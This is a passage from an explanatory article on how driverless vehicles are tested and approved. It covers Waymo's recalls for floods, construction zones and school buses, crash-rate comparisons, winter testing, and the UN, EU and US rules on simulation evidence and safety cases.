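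Finally, matched tests cover only scenarios that people have thought to write and can reproduce. Fremont and colleagues left out one group of simulated failures, in which the pedestrian started late, because these were harder to stage with their track equipment. Their program varied only the pedestrian's timing and walking distance, not friction, gradient or other traffic. Even if the simulation and track results had matched for all 1,294 versions, that would not have reduced q, the share of real driving outside the tested conditions.

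## What deployed driverless vehicles have met on the road

Driverless taxis regularly meet situations that no one included in a test. Their records are weak evidence about RL, because a commercial system combines learned networks with maps, engineered rules, remote staff and limits on where and when the cars may drive, and it is rarely clear from a crash or recall which parts, if any, came from RL. The records are better evidence about testing practice, because they include conditions that simulators, closed courses and test drives failed to prepare the cars for.

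### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas (The Washington Times, 2026), came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The flood swept the car into a creek, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Nobody was hurt.

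Waymo described the car's behaviour in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a form it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. It defined the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for floodwater on faster roads. It recalled 3,791 vehicles, its whole American fleet according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026).

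In its filing, Waymo left the field for the cause blank and described none of its simulations. Readers therefore can't tell whether the company simulated thousands of floods but trained or programmed the wrong response, or never simulated water this deep.

### Why detecting the water did not stop the car

The car had already classified the water as potentially impassable, so the failure was at least partly in how it responded. Slowing down is the right response to a puddle. Stopping on a fast road has its own risks, as a crash in Denver shows. Waymo says one of its vans stopped for a pedestrian and another vehicle hit it from behind, although witnesses told CBS News that they saw nobody crossing (*Waymo begins offering rides in Denver*).

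A system that has to weigh these risks can detect a flood and still drive into it. Suppose its designers rate driving into deep water as 50 times as bad as stopping needlessly. The car should then stop whenever the chance of deep water exceeds about 2%. If the designers also assume that slowing down removes 90% of the harm, the threshold rises to about 17%, and a car that estimates a 10% chance of deep water will slow down and carry on. Nobody outside Waymo knows whether its software worked this way, but software that did would behave as the filing describes even if the sensors had no fault.

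Slowing down helps much less in a flood than on a wet road, because deep water lifts the car. If a 2,000 kg car with an underside 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide is treated as a watertight box, every 10 cm of water above the underside supports about 810 kg, or 40% of the car's weight. The car floats when the water is about 25 cm above its underside. Its tyres then carry no load, so it can neither brake nor steer, whatever the value of μ. A current can carry it away even if it entered the water slowly.

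A simulator that represents deep water only by lowering the friction coefficient μ would not reproduce this. The simulated car would keep some grip and crawl through the flood, so a policy trained there would learn to drive slowly through deep water.

### Keeping the cars away from floods

On the day of the accident, Waymo applied an interim remedy that narrowed the cars' operational design domain. It used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. The remedy did not change how the cars decide whether to slow or stop.

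This restriction works only if the warning comes before the flooding. On 20 May, another empty Waymo got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the flooding had begun before any flash-flood advisory (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). One of the paper's videographers spent two and a half hours on what is normally a 20-minute ride because the car got stuck three times. If warnings precede 90% of floods, the restriction can prevent at most 90% of encounters with floodwater, and it does not improve how the cars behave in the rest.

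By the day after the Atlanta flood, Waymo had halted service there and in Austin, Dallas and Houston, Transport Topics reported. San Antonio had been without service since April. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reports that Waymo resumed carrying passengers in the city in September, after changing its weather alerts to react faster to heavy rain and updating the software that detects floodwater. Waymo opened the service to all riders in the city on 14 October, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026).

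These updates may be the final remedy, but Waymo's original filing and NHTSA's (2026) letter acknowledging the recall both describe that remedy as under development. No published recall document confirms that the work is finished.

Waymo suspended its San Francisco Bay Area service on November 18 because of heavy rain and local flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). Several cars had stalled in the streets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). "Stalled" could mean that the cars stopped in deep water or that they stopped short of it, which would be better than what the San Antonio car did, even if they blocked the street. Waymo paused the service again on November 23, before the next storms arrived.

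Keeping the fleet off the roads in a storm is sensible, but it means the cars collect no passenger miles in the worst weather, so their safety record is no evidence of how they would cope in it.

### Repeated entries into freeway construction zones

Waymo's cars also entered freeway construction zones, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists thirteen cases. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

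The thirteen entries fall on three dates and are not independent failures. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, whereas one human driver's mistake is little help in predicting what the next driver will do. Because of this dependence, a fleet can go a long time without an incident and then have seven in a day, which undermines the 3/n rule.

Waymo said that in the May entries the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. As with the flood, the second explanation would mean that a car can recognise a danger and still give priority to something else. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

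Waymo's cars had more closed-lane incidents in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department noted that the latest incidents came after corrective action for similar ones in May.

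Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the order covered only California, but Waymo took its cars off freeways everywhere. Later that month, it recalled 4,488 vehicles over how they handled closed lanes and, in a separate recall, over their failure to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo had already fixed the hand-signal problem when it filed that recall. At the end of November, its remedy for the closed-lane problem was still to keep the cars off freeways.

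### A software update and stopped school buses

The school-bus recall is the clearest example of a fault that testing parts separately could miss. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. Waymo's cars stopped, but some started moving again too early.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how this happened. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it had not caused this behaviour before. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, so the car moved.

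Suppose engineers had tested the new prediction method on recorded traffic and found it more accurate, then tested the yielding feature with the old predictions and found that it worked. Both results could be correct, and the car would still drive past a stopped school bus. The engineers would have found the fault only by testing the new method and the yielding feature together in front of a stopped school bus.

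The update also shows why an operating record can become outdated. Miles driven before August 2025 were evidence about a car that made different predictions. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the period between significant updates for this reason.

Waymo identified the first known event through its own monitoring on 22 September 2025. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company installed a fix on 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November. By then the cars had received 12 citations, though Waymo reported no collisions.

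According to the filing, the correction went out after "successful validation". Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the correction worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after the remedy date. The correction may still have helped. If it prevented 80% of incidents but the cars then drove more than five times as far as before, most incidents would still fall after the remedy. Some of the later incidents may also have a different cause. But the validation evidently did not establish that the cars would stay stopped for school buses.

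### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Despite these recalls, the published comparisons favour the driverless cars. A July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by American insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. It used Waymo's data and looked at rates of crashes reported to the police, according to KUNC's *Waymo has arrived in Denver* (2026). Waymo's cars were involved in 68% fewer crashes, CBS News reported.

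This comparison is more persuasive than Waymo's own figures because an outside organisation made it. Rivers quotes Waymo's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes, and the Auto.cz headline gives the company's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes. KUNC also mentions a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers. Scott Moura, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the station that the most promising finding was the lower rate of crashes with pedestrians and cyclists.

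Avoiding storms can account for only a small part of the driverless cars' lower crash rate. If people do 2% of their driving in severe weather and crash five times as often there, their average crash rate is 1.08 times their rate in ordinary weather. A driver who stayed at home in storms but was otherwise typical would then have about 7% fewer crashes. For storm avoidance to explain a 68% reduction, severe weather would have to make crashes more than 100 times as likely.

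However, the study supports a narrower claim than "safer than human drivers". None of the four cities has a snowy winter. The data end in 2024, before the change that caused the school-bus problem and before most of the 271.3 million driverless miles Waymo had driven by June 2026. The result is good evidence for the fifth rung of the ladder of claims, in those cities and with that software, but it does not settle the sixth.

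Crash counts also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus events or the autumn lane closures, so none of them would raise its crash rate. A car that drives through a work zone while the workers are at the other end avoids a collision by luck, as the simulated car did when it slid 29 m past its stopping point on an empty road.

Recall filings have the opposite weakness: they list failures but not the number of successes. Thirteen entries into construction zones could be a high or a low rate, depending on how many zones the cars passed correctly. Waymo told KUNC that its cars in California deal safely and appropriately with more than 50,000 active emergency vehicles every week. At that volume, one mistake in every 10,000 encounters would mean about five mistakes a week, enough for regular news reports of incidents.

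### Unforeseen conditions at their natural frequency

A fleet in service encounters each condition as often as it occurs in the places and weather where the fleet operates, including conditions that no engineer has thought of. If a hazard appears once in 10 million miles, a test programme of 100,000 miles has about a 1% chance of encountering it, while a fleet that drives 271.3 million miles should encounter it about 27 times. A simulation cannot produce a hazard that its designers left out, and a planned field experiment is usually far too short to encounter one this rare.

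A fleet can also meet a familiar problem in many places at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a power cut in December 2025 that affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. CBS News reported that some robotaxis shut down. Simulating one car at one dark traffic light is easy, but it reveals little about how a whole fleet would handle a blackout. Suppose 500 cars each need 30 seconds of help from a remote operator, and 20 operators are on duty. A car that asks alone gets help immediately, but if all 500 ask together, the last waits about 12 minutes, and by then the cars may have blocked the junctions.

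Gathering evidence from deployed vehicles exposes the public to their failures. For about two months, drivers, passengers and schoolchildren shared the road with cars that had the faulty school-bus response, until every car received the correction. Deployment also produces the least evidence where operators have been most cautious. After Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways, its service no longer produced evidence about closed freeway lanes, so the evidence for returning has to come from simulation, closed courses and test drives. Waymo is continuing freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

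### Taking the fleets into snow

Waymo began carrying passengers in Denver in September 2026, in an area of about 60 square miles, but was still testing its cars in snow and winter conditions in late November, according to the Los Angeles Times. Opening a service in a snowy city therefore doesn't show that the cars can carry passengers through snow.

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes the company's preparations for winter driving. Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow in places such as upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra. It used closed courses to practise losing traction on ice, and simulation to continue the work after the snow melted. According to Waymo, the software can tell snow, slush and ice from a normal road surface, and heaters and an automatic cleaning system keep the sensors clear.

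This programme is broader than any of the experiments in the earlier sections, and it mixes the right kinds of test. But the account comes from the company itself and contains no failure rates, stopping distances or friction values. Tens of thousands of miles are also far too few to establish a crash rate. By Kalra and Paddock's calculation, the cars would have to drive 1.6 million miles without a reported crash to show that they match human drivers. Moura answered "We'll see" when KUNC asked whether the cars would be safer in Denver's bad weather and roadworks.

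Waymo says that its cars adjust their speed, acceleration and braking when they detect lower traction. If a car detects ice only when its tyres begin to slip, it may already be going too fast. To stop within 20 m on a level road, it can travel at up to 64 km/h when the friction coefficient μ is 0.8, but only 32 km/h when μ is 0.2. To keep that stopping distance, it would have to slow from 64 to 32 km/h before reaching the ice. It would be especially useful to test how far ahead the car recognises the surface and how often it is wrong.

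Lorries need the same kind of evidence. Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, is extending its road tests from Virginia and Texas to the area around Ann Arbor, Michigan. In FreightWaves' *Torc Robotics takes autonomous trucks into Michigan’s snow and ice*, the company says the harsher weather will help it train and check its software before starting commercial service, planned for 2027. Its system uses learned components for perception, prediction and planning that engineers can train together but check and update separately. Separate checks make faults easier to locate, but the school-bus recall showed that Torc will also need to test the components together. Like Waymo's, these are company statements, and Torc gives no test results.

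Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, is sending a small fleet to Denver for a few months of winter testing. Its staff will drive the cars manually, according to CBS News' *Autonomous vehicle company Zoox training technology in Denver*. The fleet can record how snow affects cameras and lidar and how people drive in it, but manual driving won't test how the software controls a car on ice.

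## What regulators and standards accept as evidence

A regulator has to decide whether to allow a vehicle on the road before there are records from its deployment, so the decision has to rest on the developer's simulations, track tests and supervised drives. New international rules set out how the developer should present this evidence.

### Two UN rules for two treaties

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, a United Nations forum on vehicle regulation, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The rules are in two documents because countries belong to two different treaties.

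Under the 1958 treaty that covers UN Regulation No. 185, a national authority approves a type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and other members that apply the regulation recognise the approval. The regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that object or choose to wait.

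Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) comes under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member is expected to begin adopting some or all of the regulation into national law. A member that decides it cannot must give WP.29 its reasons in writing. GTR 26 therefore does not bind manufacturers until a country adopts it into its own rules. Bennett Jones expects Canada to update its vehicle standards in the coming years.

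The two documents ask for similar evidence. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a summary of the GTR 26 proposal, lists four main elements:

- a safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and correcting hazards;
- a combination of virtual, track and real-world tests;
- a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to go on sale;
- monitoring and reporting after the vehicle enters service.

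UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) reports that one of the drafting group's chairs told WP.29 that the rules in both documents depend more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail criteria. The guidance covers ODDs, performance in normal and critical situations, and the credibility of simulations. Its published summary doesn't mention friction or gradient, but it is only a paragraph long.

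Officials and manufacturers are still working out how to apply the rules, and held a first workshop on this in October. The European Union has had detailed rules of this kind since 2022, which show more concretely what an assessor might ask for.

### What the EU tests on a real vehicle

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, on a fixed route or in a car park. Approval cannot rest on simulation alone. The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, and may omit only those outside the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD).

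All of these tests include other road users, so a result from an empty road could not replace any of them. Even the lane-keeping test, which lasts at least five minutes, includes a car and a motorcycle, with one vehicle swerving in the lane ahead and another driving close alongside. In other tests, the vehicle has to avoid a stationary car while driving at up to its maximum speed, follow a car that brakes to a halt, and respond to an obstacle that becomes visible only when the car in front swerves around it.

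The regulation also requires the test site's characteristics, including its friction, to correspond to the ODD, and the tests must cover different environmental conditions. But it does not require every test on every surface. A team could run the lane-keeping test in the wet and the stationary-car test in the dry, which would miss the crash in the earlier braking example. The authority would have to think of running the stationary-car test in the wet, which it can request.

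Some of the regulation's numerical requirements also depend on good grip. In the car-following test, the lead car must brake at 6 m/s² or more, which requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.61 on a level road. The test therefore cannot take place at the coefficient of 0.4 used earlier for rain.

The rule for vehicles that cut in has a similar problem. If the automated vehicle is closing at 60 km/h, it must avoid a collision whenever at least 1.64 seconds remain before impact, provided the other vehicle was visible early enough. The figure comes from

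v/(2 × 6) + 0.25

where v is the closing speed in metres per second, 6 is the assumed deceleration in m/s², and 0.25 seconds allows for the brakes to respond. The regulation applies this limit whatever the environmental conditions. At a friction coefficient of 0.4, the tyres can provide only 3.92 m/s², and the vehicle needs about 2.37 seconds. Driving more slowly doesn't solve the problem, because the time allowed shrinks as well. The vehicle would have to steer around the other one, or the manufacturer would have to exclude such roads from the ODD or justify different values, which the regulation permits.

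Gradient gets less attention. The 2022 regulation mentions slopes only in its tests for parking and car parks. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added tests for automated valet parking in which testers place a small object on or just beyond a ramp. One position is within a metre of where a downward ramp reaches its constant slope. This test resembles the opening example of the stopped car beyond the crest, except that the vehicle is in a car park and is limited to 30 km/h. The minimum tests include no equivalent for fast roads.

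### Covering the rest of the ODD

No authority can test a vehicle in every combination of driving conditions. If six factors, such as speed, grip and gradient, each have four possible values, there are 4,096 combinations. At about 25 runs per half-day, the rate at GoMentum Station, testing each combination once would take 82 full days.

Under the EU regulation, manufacturers should derive additional scenarios from the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). Manufacturers list the road features, environmental conditions and road users that the vehicle could encounter, then work out how these might interact and what the vehicle should do. For critical scenarios, the regulation encourages them to combine extreme values, such as bad weather with an unusual road layout, and to go beyond values already recorded in databases. They also have to consider failures, such as a broken sensor.

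The manufacturer must satisfy the authority that the vehicle remains under safe control even in conditions that can occur in the ODD but that nobody has tested. The earlier calculation called this part of driving q. A calculation of stopping distances, supported by a few wet-road tests, might partly meet the requirement.

### How a manufacturer shows that a simulator is credible

Manufacturers may use simulation for much of this work, but they have to supply a "simulation handbook" that justifies its use. The table applies the EU's main requirements to the lane keeper's simulator.

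| The manufacturer must | For the lane keeper, this could mean |
|---|---|
| State the simulator's assumptions and limits | Disclosing that every road is level and that the car cannot skid |
| Keep records of data and software versions | Linking each of the 10,000 runs to the simulator version that produced it |
| Check the code and its numerical errors | Halving the time step and confirming that the car's path barely changes |
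| Find the settings that affect the results most | Varying steering delay, tyre stiffness and sensor noise |
| Compare the simulator with reality | Driving the same bends with a real car and comparing position and speed |
| Estimate the remaining uncertainty | Adding a safety margin to the simulated results |

The manufacturer must also show that the people who check and use the simulator have suitable training.

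Varying the settings cannot reveal an effect that the model leaves out, such as friction in the single-track model. Manufacturers also have to estimate the uncertainty that comes from the model's structure, which can reveal such omissions. They can do this by comparing the model with a different kind of model, as Zhu and colleagues did when they ran policies in both simple and detailed vehicle physics.

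The safety margin also depends on the conditions. Suppose real stopping distances differ from simulated ones by up to 0.5 m on a dry track and up to 3 m on a wet one. A simulated stop 1 m short of an obstacle would be convincing evidence of safety on the dry track but not on the wet one. The EU assessment is meant to define the range of conditions in which the simulator can support a safety argument, so results from a simulator that engineers have checked only on dry asphalt should count as evidence only for dry asphalt.

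The regulation also distinguishes open-loop simulations, in which the system receives a recorded situation that its actions cannot change, from closed-loop simulations, in which its actions affect what happens next. An open-loop simulation can show whether a lane keeper chooses a reasonable steering angle for each recorded image, but not whether small steering errors build up until the car leaves the lane.

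The regulation sets no numerical limit on how far the simulator can differ from reality. The manufacturer chooses the measures and the acceptable difference, and has to justify both. The authority reviews the documents and may also test the simulator physically. A manufacturer could submit a published count of how often simulated and real verdicts agree, like the one from GoMentum, but the regulation doesn't require one.

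A new international standard, ISO/PAS 34506:2026, offers a common method for assessing virtual test environments. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the standard qualifies an environment at three levels: how well it performs, how its developers built it, and how people use it. A simulator that reproduces dry-road driving accurately could still fail at the third level if a team used it to support a claim about ice.

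The standard can support an application under UN Regulation No. 185, but it doesn't replace the regulation's requirements. It may also need updating soon. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, an automated driving company that contributed to the standard, told Highways News that he hopes it will expand to cover the latest simulation methods.

### When a driver supervises

A lane keeper in an ordinary car would usually fall under the rules for driver assistance instead. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024, covers systems that steer, accelerate and brake while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. Assessors audit the manufacturer's documents and test the vehicle on a track and on public roads, and the manufacturer monitors the system in service. Separate annexes cover physical tests and the credibility of simulations.

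Its introduction argues that using several methods makes up for uncertainty about situations that nobody has assessed directly. This works if the methods have different gaps. If the simulation, track tests and road tests all use dry conditions, combining them adds no evidence about rain.

The supervising driver is a further safeguard, but according to the same introduction, drivers may pay less attention as a system gets better. A driver whose lane keeper has worked perfectly on dry roads for months could therefore be less prepared for the first slippery hill.

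### The position in the United States

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, without the government approval before sale that Europe requires. In January 2026, NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft of GTR 26, including on whether it conflicts with existing American standards. The agency has also studied how 81 of those standards apply to automated vehicles and other new designs (NHTSA, *Technical Translation Research*, 2025). Support for GTR 26 at the UN does not by itself change what a company must do in the United States.

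For now, much of the evidence federal regulators receive comes from vehicles already on the road. NHTSA has asked to renew and simplify its incident-reporting requirements for automated driving and driver assistance. Incident reports can reveal a failure after it happens, but the requirements don't make a company show beforehand which conditions it has tested.

### Ten thousand clean runs, submitted for approval

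Suppose a company wants EU approval for a driverless shuttle that would travel a fixed rural route at up to 80 km/h in any weather except snow. An RL policy keeps the shuttle in its lane. The company's only evidence is 10,000 one-minute simulated runs, all without a failure, on a dry, level, empty road.

Approval cannot rest on simulation alone, so an assessor could reject an application that offers only simulation results without examining any of the runs.

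| Subject | What the company submitted | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Driving task | Evidence of lane keeping | Evidence that the complete vehicle can detect and respond to other road users |
| Physical tests | None | Lane keeping near other vehicles, stopping for obstacles, following a braking car and the other tests relevant to the route |
| ODD | One dry, level road | Rain, fog, darkness, hills and traffic |
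| Simulator | Results without a handbook | Comparisons with the real shuttle, known limits and safety margins |
| Faults | None | Tests with failed sensors and other components |
| Company procedures | None | A certified safety management system and a way to report problems in service |

The EU approves the complete automated driving system. Even if the company's policy is only meant to follow a path, the company would also have to submit the software that handles traffic and show that the two work together.

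Ten thousand runs are also too few to show that the risk is acceptable. One possible target in the EU regulation is no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, showing this from operation alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for 100 shuttles running day and night. The company's runs total about 167 simulated hours and rule out only failure rates above 0.03% per run, or about one failure every 56 hours. Even if only one failure in a thousand were fatal, the death rate could still be as high as 180 times the target.

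The target is only indicative, and the company may use another method to show that the shuttle is no more dangerous than a comparable vehicle with a human driver.

The company would still need the missing rain tests if it narrowed the ODD and asked for approval only in dry weather. The shuttle must detect when conditions leave its ODD and then bring itself to a safe stop. If rain starts halfway along the route, it has to make that stop on a wet road.

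Under the regulation, vehicles should aim for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s² during such a stop. At that rate, the shuttle would need about 62 m to stop from 80 km/h. On a 10% descent with a friction coefficient of 0.4, its tyres could slow it at only about 2.9 m/s², so it would need about 84 m. Unless the company chose a level route, it would therefore still have to test braking on wet hills, even for a shuttle that never sets out in the rain.

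Using an RL policy to control the steering would change little in this review. The EU regulation applies the same tests to learned and hand-written controllers, but if a system uses algorithms that continue to learn, the manufacturer must document how the system processes data.

### Who chooses the conditions

The main strength of these rules is that they require a company to describe what it has left out. The shuttle application says "any weather except snow", so the company must provide evidence about rain, and it must disclose in the simulation handbook that the roads are level. An assessor can find the gap by comparing the two documents, without knowing anything about RL.

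But the manufacturer writes both documents. It defines the ODD, generates most of the scenarios beyond the minimum set and decides how accurate the simulator needs to be. The EU's list of conditions that a vehicle must recognise includes rain, snow, fog, light and road markings, but not friction or gradient. The list is not exhaustive, so a careful company would add them, but a less careful one might describe its route as "rural roads" without mentioning a 10% descent.

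The authority can partly correct this by choosing the test parameters, adding scenarios from within the ODD and witnessing tests. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason not to define the ODD too narrowly, since few customers would buy a shuttle that stops whenever it rains. But the authority spot-checks the safety argument, and spot checks are more likely to find a weakness in what the argument covers than an issue it leaves out.

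Stricter pass-or-fail tests would make decisions more consistent, but developers could train for them. An RL policy that has practised thousands of times behind a car braking at exactly 6 m/s² might pass that test and respond badly to a car braking at 4 m/s² on a bend. Training for the test is harder when the authority can vary it, but authorities may then differ in how much they require. Under the 1958 treaty, an approval from the least demanding authority could still be valid in other countries, so the guidance document and workshops are important for making assessments more alike.

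Once a vehicle is approved in the EU, manufacturers must report serious crashes without delay and report each year whether the vehicle performs as the original assessment predicted. If they change the vehicle to deal with a serious hazard they had not foreseen, as Waymo did after the San Antonio flood, they have a month to report it. EU rules also currently cap most fully automated vehicles at 1,500 registrations per type each year, although the Commission has begun lifting the limit for valet parking.

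These rules apply to companies seeking approval for a vehicle, not to research papers. An academic can publish the same 10,000 runs and call the policy safe without writing a simulation handbook. Requiring a full handbook would be excessive for an early experiment, but a paper could state the intended ODD, the conditions tested and the simulator's known limits in a few lines.
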